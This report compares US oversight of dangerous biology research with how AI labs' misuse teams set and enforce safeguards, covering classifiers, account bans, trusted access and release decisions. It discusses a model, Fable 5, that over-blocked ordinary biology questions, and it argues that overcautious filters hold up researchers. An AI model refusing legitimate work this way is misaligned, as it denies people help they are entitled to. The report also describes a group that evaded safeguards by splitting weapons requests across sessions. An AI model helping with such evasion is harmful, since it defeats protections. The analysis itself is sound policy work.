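# What AI labs' misuse teams can learn from the oversight of dangerous biology research

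## The two systems: biology oversight and misuse teams at AI labs

Dual-use research has a good purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop, and that stock could make people ill if someone stole it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gives this example in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains why its Fable 5 model had been turning away so many ordinary biology questions.

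Since the 1970s, biologists and their institutions, funders and journals have had to decide which useful research is too dangerous to do, fund or publish. AI companies have faced this kind of problem only recently, and the largest now employ people who decide what a model may answer and who may use it. In this report, "misuse team" means the staff of an AI company who set, run and enforce its protections against harmful use of its models, whatever the company calls them.

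### Who can stop a biology project

Biosafety prevents accidents with pathogens, such as a technician infecting herself or a leak from a laboratory. Biosecurity prevents theft and deliberate misuse, so a biosecurity officer can't assume, as a biosafety officer can, that everyone in the building wants to prevent harm. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) includes information in what biosecurity protects, so stealing a file can be a breach even if no pathogen is taken.

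In the United States, five parties can stop a project or prevent publication of its results. The first to act is the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project and is responsible for the grant. Under the 2026 policy, the investigator must judge whether the work falls in a prohibited or doubtful category before applying for federal money, and must attest to the answer in writing. If a project already under way turns out to be prohibited, the investigator must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours.

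Next, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews the biological experiments of the institution's own scientists. If research could meet the policy's definition of dangerous, the institution must also have a review entity of at least five qualified members, who assess the risks and benefits with the investigator.

The funder can refuse to fund the work. Federal agencies check the investigators' statements, look for dangerous work that the investigators missed, and can bar an institution that breaks the rules from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government also has a single independent body that reviews doubtful projects and recommends to the agency what to do about them.

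Most of this power depends on federal funding. The Congressional Research Service, in *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), described US oversight as a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance, with no overarching statute. The Federal Select Agent Program is a partial exception, because its rules on who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins are binding regardless of who funds the work. Federal policy has mostly not covered private research that involves none of those agents. The 2026 policy "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funds to adopt equivalent procedures, and failing to do so may count against them if they later seek federal funding.

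The last check is the journal, where an editor can reject a paper or ask the authors to leave something out. The experiment is over by then, so the editor can limit only an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US panel, has advised on dual-use research and its publication. Under federal policy, journals largely decide for themselves how to handle such papers, and the 2026 text contains only a suggestion that editors consider a stricter review.

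### The US rules since 1976

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is the narrow subset of dual-use research that US policy singled out for extra review from 2012 to 2026. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Plenty of it is harmless, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin. The dispute is about work that makes pathogens more dangerous.

- **1976.** The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued Guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. The Guidelines required institutions to set up review committees, the forerunners of today's IBCs.
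- **2012.** The government told federal agencies to search the research they fund for DURC.
- **2014.** A second DURC policy gave research institutions the duty to find and manage such work in their own laboratories.
- **2017.** Under a framework known as P3CO, the health department began to review proposals for work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning pathogens that research has made more likely to cause a pandemic, before funding them.
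- **May 2024.** The White House science office released one policy to cover both DURC and the pathogens under P3CO. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.
- **May 2025.** On May 5, one day before that date, the White House issued an executive order that told the science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Institutions had already prepared for the old one, as the Congressional Research Service noted, and NIH withdrew its instructions for it two days later.
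- **July 2026.** The replacement, dated July 20, came more than ten months late. The administration made it public on July 28, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and bars federal funding for a category it calls dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF).

Agencies and institutions have 180 days from July 20, until mid-January 2027, to write their guidance and set up their committees for the new system. The 2025 order's suspension of funding stays in force until that work is complete.

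### How a misuse team works

AI companies protect their models in layers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists safeguards against biological misuse. Developers can remove hazardous material from a model's training data and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They can run classifiers, automatic filters that judge whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted category, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns over time. They can also limit who can use the model, for instance by checking identities.

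Anthropic's misuse team is called Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its members come from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The policy writers draft the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may and may not do with Claude. They also test it. Outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety identify areas of concern, and the team checks how the model responds to difficult prompts. The team applies what it learns to the rules and shares it with the colleagues who train the model.

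After a model is released to the public, classifiers monitor its use in real time. Anthropic builds them from versions of Claude and runs several at once, each to detect one type of harm. When a classifier flags an exchange, the system may add instructions that steer the model's answer, or stop the answer. Anthropic handled biology requests to Fable 5 differently. As of August 2026, blocked requests went to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and had expected many false positives (legitimate requests that a filter flags or blocks as dangerous). A retrained classifier reduced the number of biology requests sent to Opus 5 by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

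A filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project split into harmless-looking pieces. To catch such projects, Anthropic summarizes a user's exchanges and examines the summaries for the account as a whole. It also employs investigators, and its *Threat Intelligence* describes their routine. They detect suspicious activity and work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts, share their findings with the people who maintain the classifiers and policies, and, where relevant, tell governments and other companies.

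Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. In one of the weapons cases, a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons had spread its work over many sessions and hidden its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The company banned the accounts and shared what it knew with public and private partners, but it had evidence that the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude and so could be used after the ban. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also bans accounts and has published reports on misuse cases since 2024.

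People above the misuse team decide whether to release a model, and the team supplies part of the evidence. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment and the release plans that depend on it. They then report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve.

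Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the technical staff's work before a release decision. The group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and recommends to leadership whether release is safe enough. OpenAI (2025) told governments ahead of the Paris AI summit that a board committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved its safety concerns. Those arrangements date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May 2026 for new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation.

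Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which defines levels of capability at which a model without safeguards could help cause severe harm. The level for biological and similar weapons depends on uplift, which is how much a tool increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other sources already allow. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. Once a model reaches the level, staff assemble safeguards, which may include monitoring, account moderation and user verification, and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" has to agree before the model is released to outside users, but Google does not say which people or committee this is.

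### Four decisions and their biological counterparts

A misuse team makes or contributes to four decisions: what the model answers, who gets access to it, which hazardous tests the lab runs, and what the lab publishes. Biologists and their overseers face a version of each.

Decisions about answers are by far the most frequent. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, so people set the rules in advance and software applies them. The counterpart in biology is the review of a proposed experiment, in which a committee or funder approves the experiment, asks for changes or rejects it.

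Access controls include bans and trusted access, which gives vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programs through which life scientists and security teams can apply for trusted access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions. In biology, the Federal Select Agent Program decides who may hold the listed pathogens.

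To find out whether a model is dangerous, a lab may have to do something hazardous itself. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants used models without special protections to try to plan the acquisition of a hypothetical biological weapon, while a control group had only the internet. Biodefense experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude, especially those with Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic calls such written exercises imperfect proxies for real-world attempts, and a small laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight participants and basic tasks, had found no evidence of uplift. Before any of these trials, someone at the company had to decide that the answer was worth removing the model's protections. A biologist who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous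 in order to understand a threat faces the same sort of decision, as do the committee and funder who review the plan.

The fourth is publication. Anthropic commits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It may redact passages that could be used to cause harm, but it has to disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. The investigators' reports on misuse raise a similar question, since a detailed account of how someone got past the safeguards can warn other companies but also show attackers how to do the same. In biology, the authors and the journal editor decide whether to publish a finding in full, leave out details or hold it back.

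## How far an AI lab resembles a biology institution

The argument for using biology's methods inside an AI lab rests on four premises:

- Harmful and useful work look alike in content, so banning whole topics would block too much.
- Experts can tell harmful work from useful work if they know the context.
- The reviewer controls a step that the work has to pass.
- A refusal at that step prevents harm instead of moving it elsewhere.

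If people could recognize harmful work by its subject, a list of banned subjects could replace reviewers. If any of the other premises is false, review takes up people's time and prevents little. Even in biology, these premises hold only in part. An AI lab has firmer control than a biology institution over work done on its own servers, but it knows far less about the people doing the work.

### Proposals to borrow from biology

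*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) proposed that each AI lab set up a catastrophic risk review board, modelled partly on the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board would include at least one person from each of the lab's technical safety, governance and security teams. Before the lab published a paper or shared a model, the board would advise the lab's leaders to go ahead, hold back or leave something out. Researchers would ideally consult the board before they began to write, because a finished project is harder to restrict. Wasil and colleagues worried that members who advised against a popular release might face retaliation. They left each lab to decide whether the board's decisions would be binding.

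The paper predicts that the board would have little to do. OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022, and at such rates the paper estimates that only 3 to 10 decisions would need a full review. But the board would deal only with what the lab itself releases, not with the far more numerous requests from users.

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) adapts the seven categories the NSABB used to define DURC to language models. Some of the adaptations are close. For example, the category for research that helps a pathogen evade detection now covers models that make digital systems behave in undetectable ways. Others are a stretch. The category for changing the range of hosts a pathogen can infect now covers the low cost of running a model, which widens the range of people who can misuse it. The paper concludes that research on large language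 models and other generative AI can count as DURC.

That conclusion defeats the purpose of the category. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?*, recounts that the NSABB created DURC because nearly all life science could be misused and reviewers needed something narrower. A label that covers a whole field doesn't help anyone decide which request to refuse. Grinbaum and Adomaitis value the label partly as a political signal, and they acknowledge the weaknesses of the original DURC category. US guidance asked scientists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across fourteen kinds of damage, and working biologists could hardly apply it.

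*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, May 2025) is the most usable of the three proposals. It covers models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. It matches each kind of research that US policy singled out for review with something an AI model might become able to do. Only one of its examples had been fully achieved and validated at the time. It proposes that testers measure what a model can do, not whether it knows about particular pathogens, and start with abilities that could help cause a pandemic. Developers would decide before testing what result is unacceptable and what they will do if a model reaches it.

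Pannu and colleagues use what biologists have learned about which properties make a pathogen dangerous, but they don't adopt biology's review committees. Their proposal therefore depends much less on the four premises than a review board does. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) keeps institutional review as one of many safeguards for AI systems that carry out research, alongside logging, user verification, screening by the companies that supply materials, and human approval of high-risk experiments.

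### Harmful and useful work look alike

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that in biology, the materials and technology for weapons and for research often overlap, which makes misuse hard to tell from beneficial work.

This problem is worse for an AI lab, because a grant application describes a whole project, while a question to a chatbot may be one sentence long. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker could type the same question. Sorting questions by subject works badly, as Anthropic found with its launch rules for Fable 5.

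However, some misuse can be identified without judging its context. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says it made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026. About 84% came from software that matches uploaded files against known child sexual abuse material. This material is illegal whatever the user's purpose, so a list of known files is enough to identify it, and a biology-style review would add nothing.

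### Experts disagree even when they have context

Reviewers in biology get a written plan and can question the people who wrote it. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) tested how much experienced reviewers agree in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. They wrote 4 to 8 pages of background on each of four real projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. In 2021, 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students rated the projects using questions adapted from the US government's guide to dual use research of concern (DURC). Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers rated each project.

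The experts' risk ratings for two of the projects spanned four of the five points on the scale. Two experts picked at random agreed on only about 60% of the precautions they could recommend. Greene and colleagues found no evidence that experts' ratings varied less than students' did. They also asked the students to rate each project before and after working through the official questions, which made no measurable difference to the ratings.

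Two of the eight experts wanted the team to stop a project meant to protect crops from bacterial infection. If those eight are typical, a committee of five drawn at random would have a 24% chance of including nobody who wanted to stop it. One of the eight wanted to stop a project to make a psychiatric research drug more cheaply, which raises that chance to 51%. Whether a project goes ahead could therefore depend on which institution reviews it.

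The study probably exaggerates the disagreement, because Greene and colleagues chose borderline projects, and their reviewers worked alone and couldn't question the project teams. Several reviewers complained that they lacked information, but a misuse team usually has even less. If specialists disagree after reading eight pages about a project, there is little reason to expect agreement about a single question from an unknown account. Software can at least apply the same rule to everyone, which no set of separate committees can do. But the people who write the rule may still disagree about where to draw the line, and if the rule is wrong, the software will repeat the error in every case it applies to.

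Biology's record doesn't show how often reviewers judge risks correctly. After 2003, the journals of the American Society for Microbiology gave extra security review to 3 manuscripts in a sample of 16,000. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason. Very little of the work may have been dangerous, or editors and reviewers may not have recognized the danger. Rappert suspects the numbers are low partly because of how people look for concerns and describe them, and he notes the lack of information about what reviews decided.

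### Volume, speed and anonymity

The biosafety committee at Seoul National University reviews about 200 protocols (written plans for experiments) a year, according to *Improvement plans on the operation of the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee*. It has twelve members and one administrator. US biosafety offices are often small too. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 520 people in the field. Of those who gave the number of biosafety and biosecurity staff at their workplace, 43% put it at two or fewer. Only 126 respondents worked somewhere that did research subject to the policy on dual use research of concern (DURC).

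Committee review is also slow. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* covers 15 university boards that review research on human subjects. Three slow boards took a median of 57 days to review a study, and the other twelve took 28.5. Biosafety committees may be quicker or slower, but a wait of weeks would be normal in this kind of work.

ChatGPT users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, 200 messages arrive in less than a hundredth of a second. Most messages have nothing to do with pathogens, but even if OpenAI set aside for human review only the share that Nature's publisher flagged, 28 in 74,000, its staff would have nearly a million to read every day.

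Enforcement is on a similar scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the same months a year earlier. Neither figure is a count of dangerous people. The 2026 total can include accounts that broke the terms of service or the rules on supported regions. The earlier notes mention only the Usage Policy, so some of the rise may come from a change in what the company counts. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. An appeal is probably the closest equivalent in this work to a committee's review of a written case. About 2,200 appeals arrive every day, eleven times the number of cases the Seoul committee handles in a year.

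The committee knows its applicants, who are colleagues with a training record, a laboratory nearby and a job to lose. A misuse team often sees only an account, and without an identity check anyone can claim to be a virologist. In spring 2026 Anthropic was introducing such checks for "a few use cases", according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026).

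People therefore can't review ordinary requests as they come in. If a method from biology requires a meeting, labs can use it only when writing the rules beforehand, when investigating accounts afterwards, or in a few unusual cases such as the release of a new model.

The gap may narrow, because AI can also write research proposals. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that committees for human and animal research may face many more proposals, and suggests automated checks for low-risk, standardized studies. People would still review sensitive ones. Biology committees would then work much as misuse teams do today.

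### Records and rule changes

A misuse team has one large advantage over a committee because it can go back and check what people did. A committee approves a plan and then depends mostly on the scientists to report what they did. An AI company can keep users' exchanges with its model, as far as its privacy rules allow, and examine them again when it learns something new. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations with an automated process designed to protect privacy. The study's purpose was to learn what people use the product for, but a misuse team could use the same approach to test a proposed rule on last month's requests and see whom it would have blocked.

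Biologists have no records as convenient as an AI lab's stored cases. Greene and colleagues had to recruit experts and prepare the background material by hand to compare reviewers' judgments on just four old projects. An AI lab could repeat that kind of comparison on thousands of cases. However, its records contain what a person asked the model but not what the person then did in a laboratory.

AI labs can also change their rules much faster. US institutions have 180 days to prepare for the July 2026 policy, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can change a filter for every user within a day. Mistakes spread just as fast, so an overcautious filter holds up biologists everywhere at once, rather than only the scientists at one institution, as an overcautious biosafety committee does.

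### Control over a step the work must pass

The US has controlled biology research mainly through federal funding, which gives the government little control over private research. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) lists this weakness among the lessons of past oversight. Some institutions review more than they have to. In the survey by Gillum and colleagues, 52% of academic respondents reported dual-use reviews of experiments that the DURC policy didn't cover, compared with 28% of respondents at commercial organizations. The commercial group was small, so the 28% is only a rough figure, but it gives no reason to expect companies to volunteer for more review than universities do.

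Grinbaum and Adomaitis see a serious limit on applying the DURC framework to AI, because private companies pay for most AI development and governments therefore can't enforce the framework through funding. This is a real obstacle for a government overseeing labs, but it matters much less to a lab overseeing its users. Every request to a model on the lab's servers passes through the lab's software, which can block it. A biosafety committee has no comparable control over an experiment in progress.

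The lab loses this control when it lets others download the model. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the leading ones in detail. Of those classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. There was no correlation between how easily a tool could be misused and how freely people could get it, so developers evidently weren't guarding the riskier tools more closely.

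Precautions taken before release may not last either. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, left out data on viruses that infect humans, but another team later recovered a modest part of the missing ability. A biosafety committee can tell a scientist to stop an experiment it has already approved, but a developer can't stop people from running copies of a model on their own computers.

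### Whether a refusal prevents harm

A user who is refused may try a rival's model. Even without rivals, the value of a refusal depends on what an attacker could have done with the answer and what everyone else loses without it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare these effects for published research.

Publishing a finding helps attackers if they can use it and couldn't have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders under the same conditions, but they also need people to work on a defence, an effective defence has to exist, and there must be an affordable way to distribute it. Publishing a software flaw usually favours defenders, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. It therefore makes sense to publish a flaw once the software's maker has had time to fix it.

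In other fields, research on threats is less useful for defense. Some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, so research on making a pathogen may give defenders little they can use. Nuclear engineering research is even less useful to them, since a centrifuge design doesn't help people build better bunkers.

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a debate over GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI at first withheld in 2019. Critics of that decision had reasoned from computer security, where openness tends to help defenders. But AI misuse often exploits social habits that no software update will change, such as trusting a familiar voice. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than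 in computer security.

The objection to borrowing from computer security also applies to biology. Biologists' caution makes sense for hazards with slow or missing defences, so it suits a request for help with a dangerous pathogen. If an AI lab were as cautious about software flaws, it could deprive programmers of what they need to fix them. A misuse team handles both kinds of request, so it can't take all its rules from biology.

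Some later researchers doubt that it is useful to decide whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, since defenders will want to improve their position either way. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) instead examines whether and how AI shifts the balance. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the way a company releases a model is one influence on the balance, because it affects how quickly and widely both sides can adopt the model.

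Comparing AI with biology can be useful even where the two fields differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how writers compare AI with nuclear technology and finds that they often do so in ways that don't require the two to be similar, for instance to learn what won't work. An AI lab can likewise learn from biology rules that applied only where there was federal grant funding, even if the lab doesn't resemble a university. Biology is also more similar to AI than nuclear technology is. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that nuclear weapons need rare materials and a government's effort, while individuals and small groups can build or adapt language models.

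Unlike a published paper, a model's answer goes to one person, so a lab could in principle help the defender and refuse the attacker, if it has enough context to tell them apart. A refusal should matter most for people skilled enough to use the answer but not to work it out themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

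In trials, how much AI helped novices depended on the task. In a randomized study of 153 people, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. On computer-based tasks in a 2026 study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. These results suggest that a model's refusal deprives novices of more help with planning than with laboratory work, where hands-on skill is still a barrier. However, models have improved since mid-2025, and one later analysis argues that such laboratory trials understate the risk.

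Scientists defend publishing a paper by arguing that a competing group will soon release the same information anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think scientists should disregard this argument and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. An AI lab can use the same test to decide what to refuse, but the test assumes that other labs will adopt the same policy. If they don't, a refusal that passes the test may do little more than send the user to a competitor.

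## Deciding which research or requests count as dangerous

Someone has to define what counts as dangerous before anyone can review an experiment or block a request. Biologists have tried three ways. They can list particular pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, and review work on those. They can name types of experiment, such as those that make any pathogen spread more easily. Or they can judge each project by its expected outcome, for example whether it could cause an epidemic.

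A list of pathogens is the easiest to apply, because an administrator with no scientific training can check it in a minute. But it misses every pathogen nobody thought to add, and it catches a lot of harmless work on the pathogens it names. Judging by type of experiment covers new pathogens too, although it also catches many ordinary studies. Judging by outcome comes closest to what people worry about, but it requires a prediction, and Greene and colleagues found that experienced reviewers often disagree about risk.

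### From seven experiments to seven outcomes

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. The committee named seven types of experiment that scientists should discuss with informed colleagues before starting, or at least before publishing in full. It didn't limit these types to experiments on a list of pathogens.

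The 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) added a list of 15 agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. Federal agencies had to look for projects that involved any of them, then check whether the project could be expected to produce one of seven effects. A project that met both conditions was DURC only if someone could directly misapply its results to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The 2014 policy for research institutions used the same 15 agents and seven effects.

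Checking the list first took almost no time and removed most projects, so reviewers had to make the difficult judgment about misuse only for the few that were left.

The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 drops the list and keeps the seven effects, which it calls outcomes. Its drafters describe this as a move from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The table compares the three sets.

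| Fink report, 2004 | DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | July 2026 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effect without a clinical or agricultural justification | Disrupting a beneficial immune response or a vaccine's effect |
| Resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs | Resistance to useful drugs or preventive measures, or evasion of detection | Same |
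| Evasion of diagnosis or detection | Included in the row above | Included in the row above |
| Making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Enhancing an agent's harmful consequences | Same, and expressly includes mirror organisms |
| Making a pathogen more transmissible | Increasing stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate | Same |
| Changing which hosts a pathogen infects | Changing which hosts or tissues an agent infects | Same |
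| Turning an agent or toxin into a weapon | No separate category | No separate category |
| No separate category | Making a host population more susceptible | Same |
| No separate category | Re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent from the list | Re-creating any extinct or eradicated agent |

(Mirror organisms are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.)

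Two small changes of wording affect which research counts as dangerous. The DURC policies excluded work on immunity and vaccines that had a clinical or agricultural justification. In 2026 that exception was removed from the category, and under a footnote reviewers are instead to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. Without the list, almost any microbe also qualifies, because the 2026 definition of a biological agent covers any microorganism, or part of one, that can harm a human, an animal, a plant or another living organism. Read literally, that includes viruses that infect only bacteria. Scientists who hope to treat infections with such viruses may want to change which bacteria the viruses infect, and changing an agent's hosts is one of the seven outcomes.

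The drafters presumably didn't mean to ban that. The second half of the definition excludes it, because research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Without the list, whether research counts as DGOF depends almost entirely on this phrase.

### What the 2026 tests require

The policy describes "significant negative societal consequences" as an event with substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. "Substantially" is little more precise than "significant", but the examples help. One is an agent that spreads uncontrolled and puts so many people in hospital that the health system can't function properly. Another is the loss of trade in an important farm commodity. Smaller effects in several sectors can add up to a significant one, and an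 information hazard can count too.

A reviewer also has to judge how likely the research is to lead to one of the seven outcomes. The policy bars federal money for research that is meant to produce one of them, does produce one or has a "substantial risk" of doing so. Research that "could potentially" lead to one goes to the new independent review body, which checks that it isn't DGOF. The policy gives no number for either phrase and explains likelihood only in its entry for "has the potential", which applies when people with relevant expertise would generally expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They needn't be confident that it will happen, but an outcome they think is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count.

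This improves on the older guidance in one respect, because scientists no longer have to consider highly unlikely scenarios. But the policy doesn't say whether the threshold should fall as the possible harm grows. Most people would call a 2% chance of a failed experiment trivial, but not a 2% chance of a pandemic. The policy also gives no example of a project above or below the threshold.

Work done entirely on a computer is mostly outside the ban, even if it produces a design for a new agent. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent, or if the computing involves a foreign country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. A White House group will monitor research that combines biology and AI. In the meantime, a company whose model can help with such designs has to write its own definition of dangerous work.

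### A pathogen that isn't on the list

Coronaviruses were not among the 15 agents in the DURC policies. Concern about US-funded work in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes Covid helped bring about the 2024 rules, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Officials can add a pathogen to a list after it surprises them, but until then the list doesn't cover it. Lists of named agents also go out of date faster than most rules, and Wolinetz (2024) told a US Senate committee that policy seldom moves as fast as science.

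A test of outcomes can also miss a pathogen if it measures the wrong thing. P3CO had no list and covered pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that government advisers wanted to extend reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. Covid kills a much smaller share of the people it infects than Ebola does, but it devastated the world because it infected so many. Reviewers who judged viruses mainly by fatality rate could have missed a similar one.

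The 2024 policy tried to combine a longer list with descriptions of outcomes. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for stricter rules for more than a decade, gave the policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). The May 2025 order came before anyone could see how well the policy worked.

### A result nobody expected

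In 2001 a team in Canberra reported on a mousepox virus it had altered in the hope of controlling mice by making them infertile. The virus instead killed mice that should have been resistant, including some that the team had vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, so no list of dangerous agents would have included it. A review based on expected outcomes would probably have passed the project too, because the team expected only to reduce the number of mice. The result matches the first of Fink's types, a vaccine made ineffective, but nobody could have been sure of that before seeing the result.

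The word "achieves" in the 2026 policy covers such cases. Research can become DGOF halfway through, whatever its purpose, so investigators have to keep checking their work against the definition. The societal consequences of the mousepox research would have come mainly from the information, since people feared that someone could apply the same idea to a human virus. The policy covers that by mentioning information hazards. Its weak point is that it relies on the scientists themselves to notice a problem. If they fail to recognize and report an unanticipated case, they risk the five-year funding ban. Cautious investigators will therefore report anything doubtful, but less cautious ones have some reason not to look very hard.

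An AI company can check for unexpected hazards more easily. An innocent question can lead to a hazardous answer, and a long task can move on to subjects that the first request didn't mention. Anthropic trains its biology classifier to detect harmful output from Fable 5 as well as requests for it, so the check doesn't depend on the user admitting that something has gone wrong.

### The projects halted in 2025

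The best test so far of a broad definition came from the executive order of May 2025, which predates the 2026 policy. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and defined it. Within a day, experts told Science that the wording was vague and too broad and could stop studies with little risk and large benefits, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Lipsitch gave the order cautious support.

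NIH then had to apply the order's wording to its own grants, and announced how in *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), a notice of June 18. The notice's definition opens with research that could cause disease by enhancing an agent's "pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", according to the University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025). That clause alone would cover a fairly small number of projects, but the order also listed categories of outcome, including resistance to useful drugs.

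By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Science, Nature and the Washington Post reported on the suspensions. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. NIH had flagged 12 of those under the category for drug resistance. In a letter to the White House that Science obtained, NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

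Tuberculosis probably ended up on the list because the bacterium is already resistant to many drugs, and researchers have to study how resistance arises to overcome it. Most of the suspended projects looked for the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, according to Treatment Action Group. Some set out to weaken the bacterium. The group has an obvious interest in the funding, but others objected too. The American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organizations that the suspended grants included research "long recognized as essential to public health" (ASM, 2025).

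How the projects got there is more troubling. The Washington Post reported that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had judged safe. The reviewers and their superior applied the same definition to the same projects and reached opposite conclusions, and the wording was loose enough to allow both. When a definition is this vague, the last person to apply it decides the outcome. Tuberculosis wasn't among the 15 agents covered by the DURC policies, so this dispute wouldn't have arisen under those rules.

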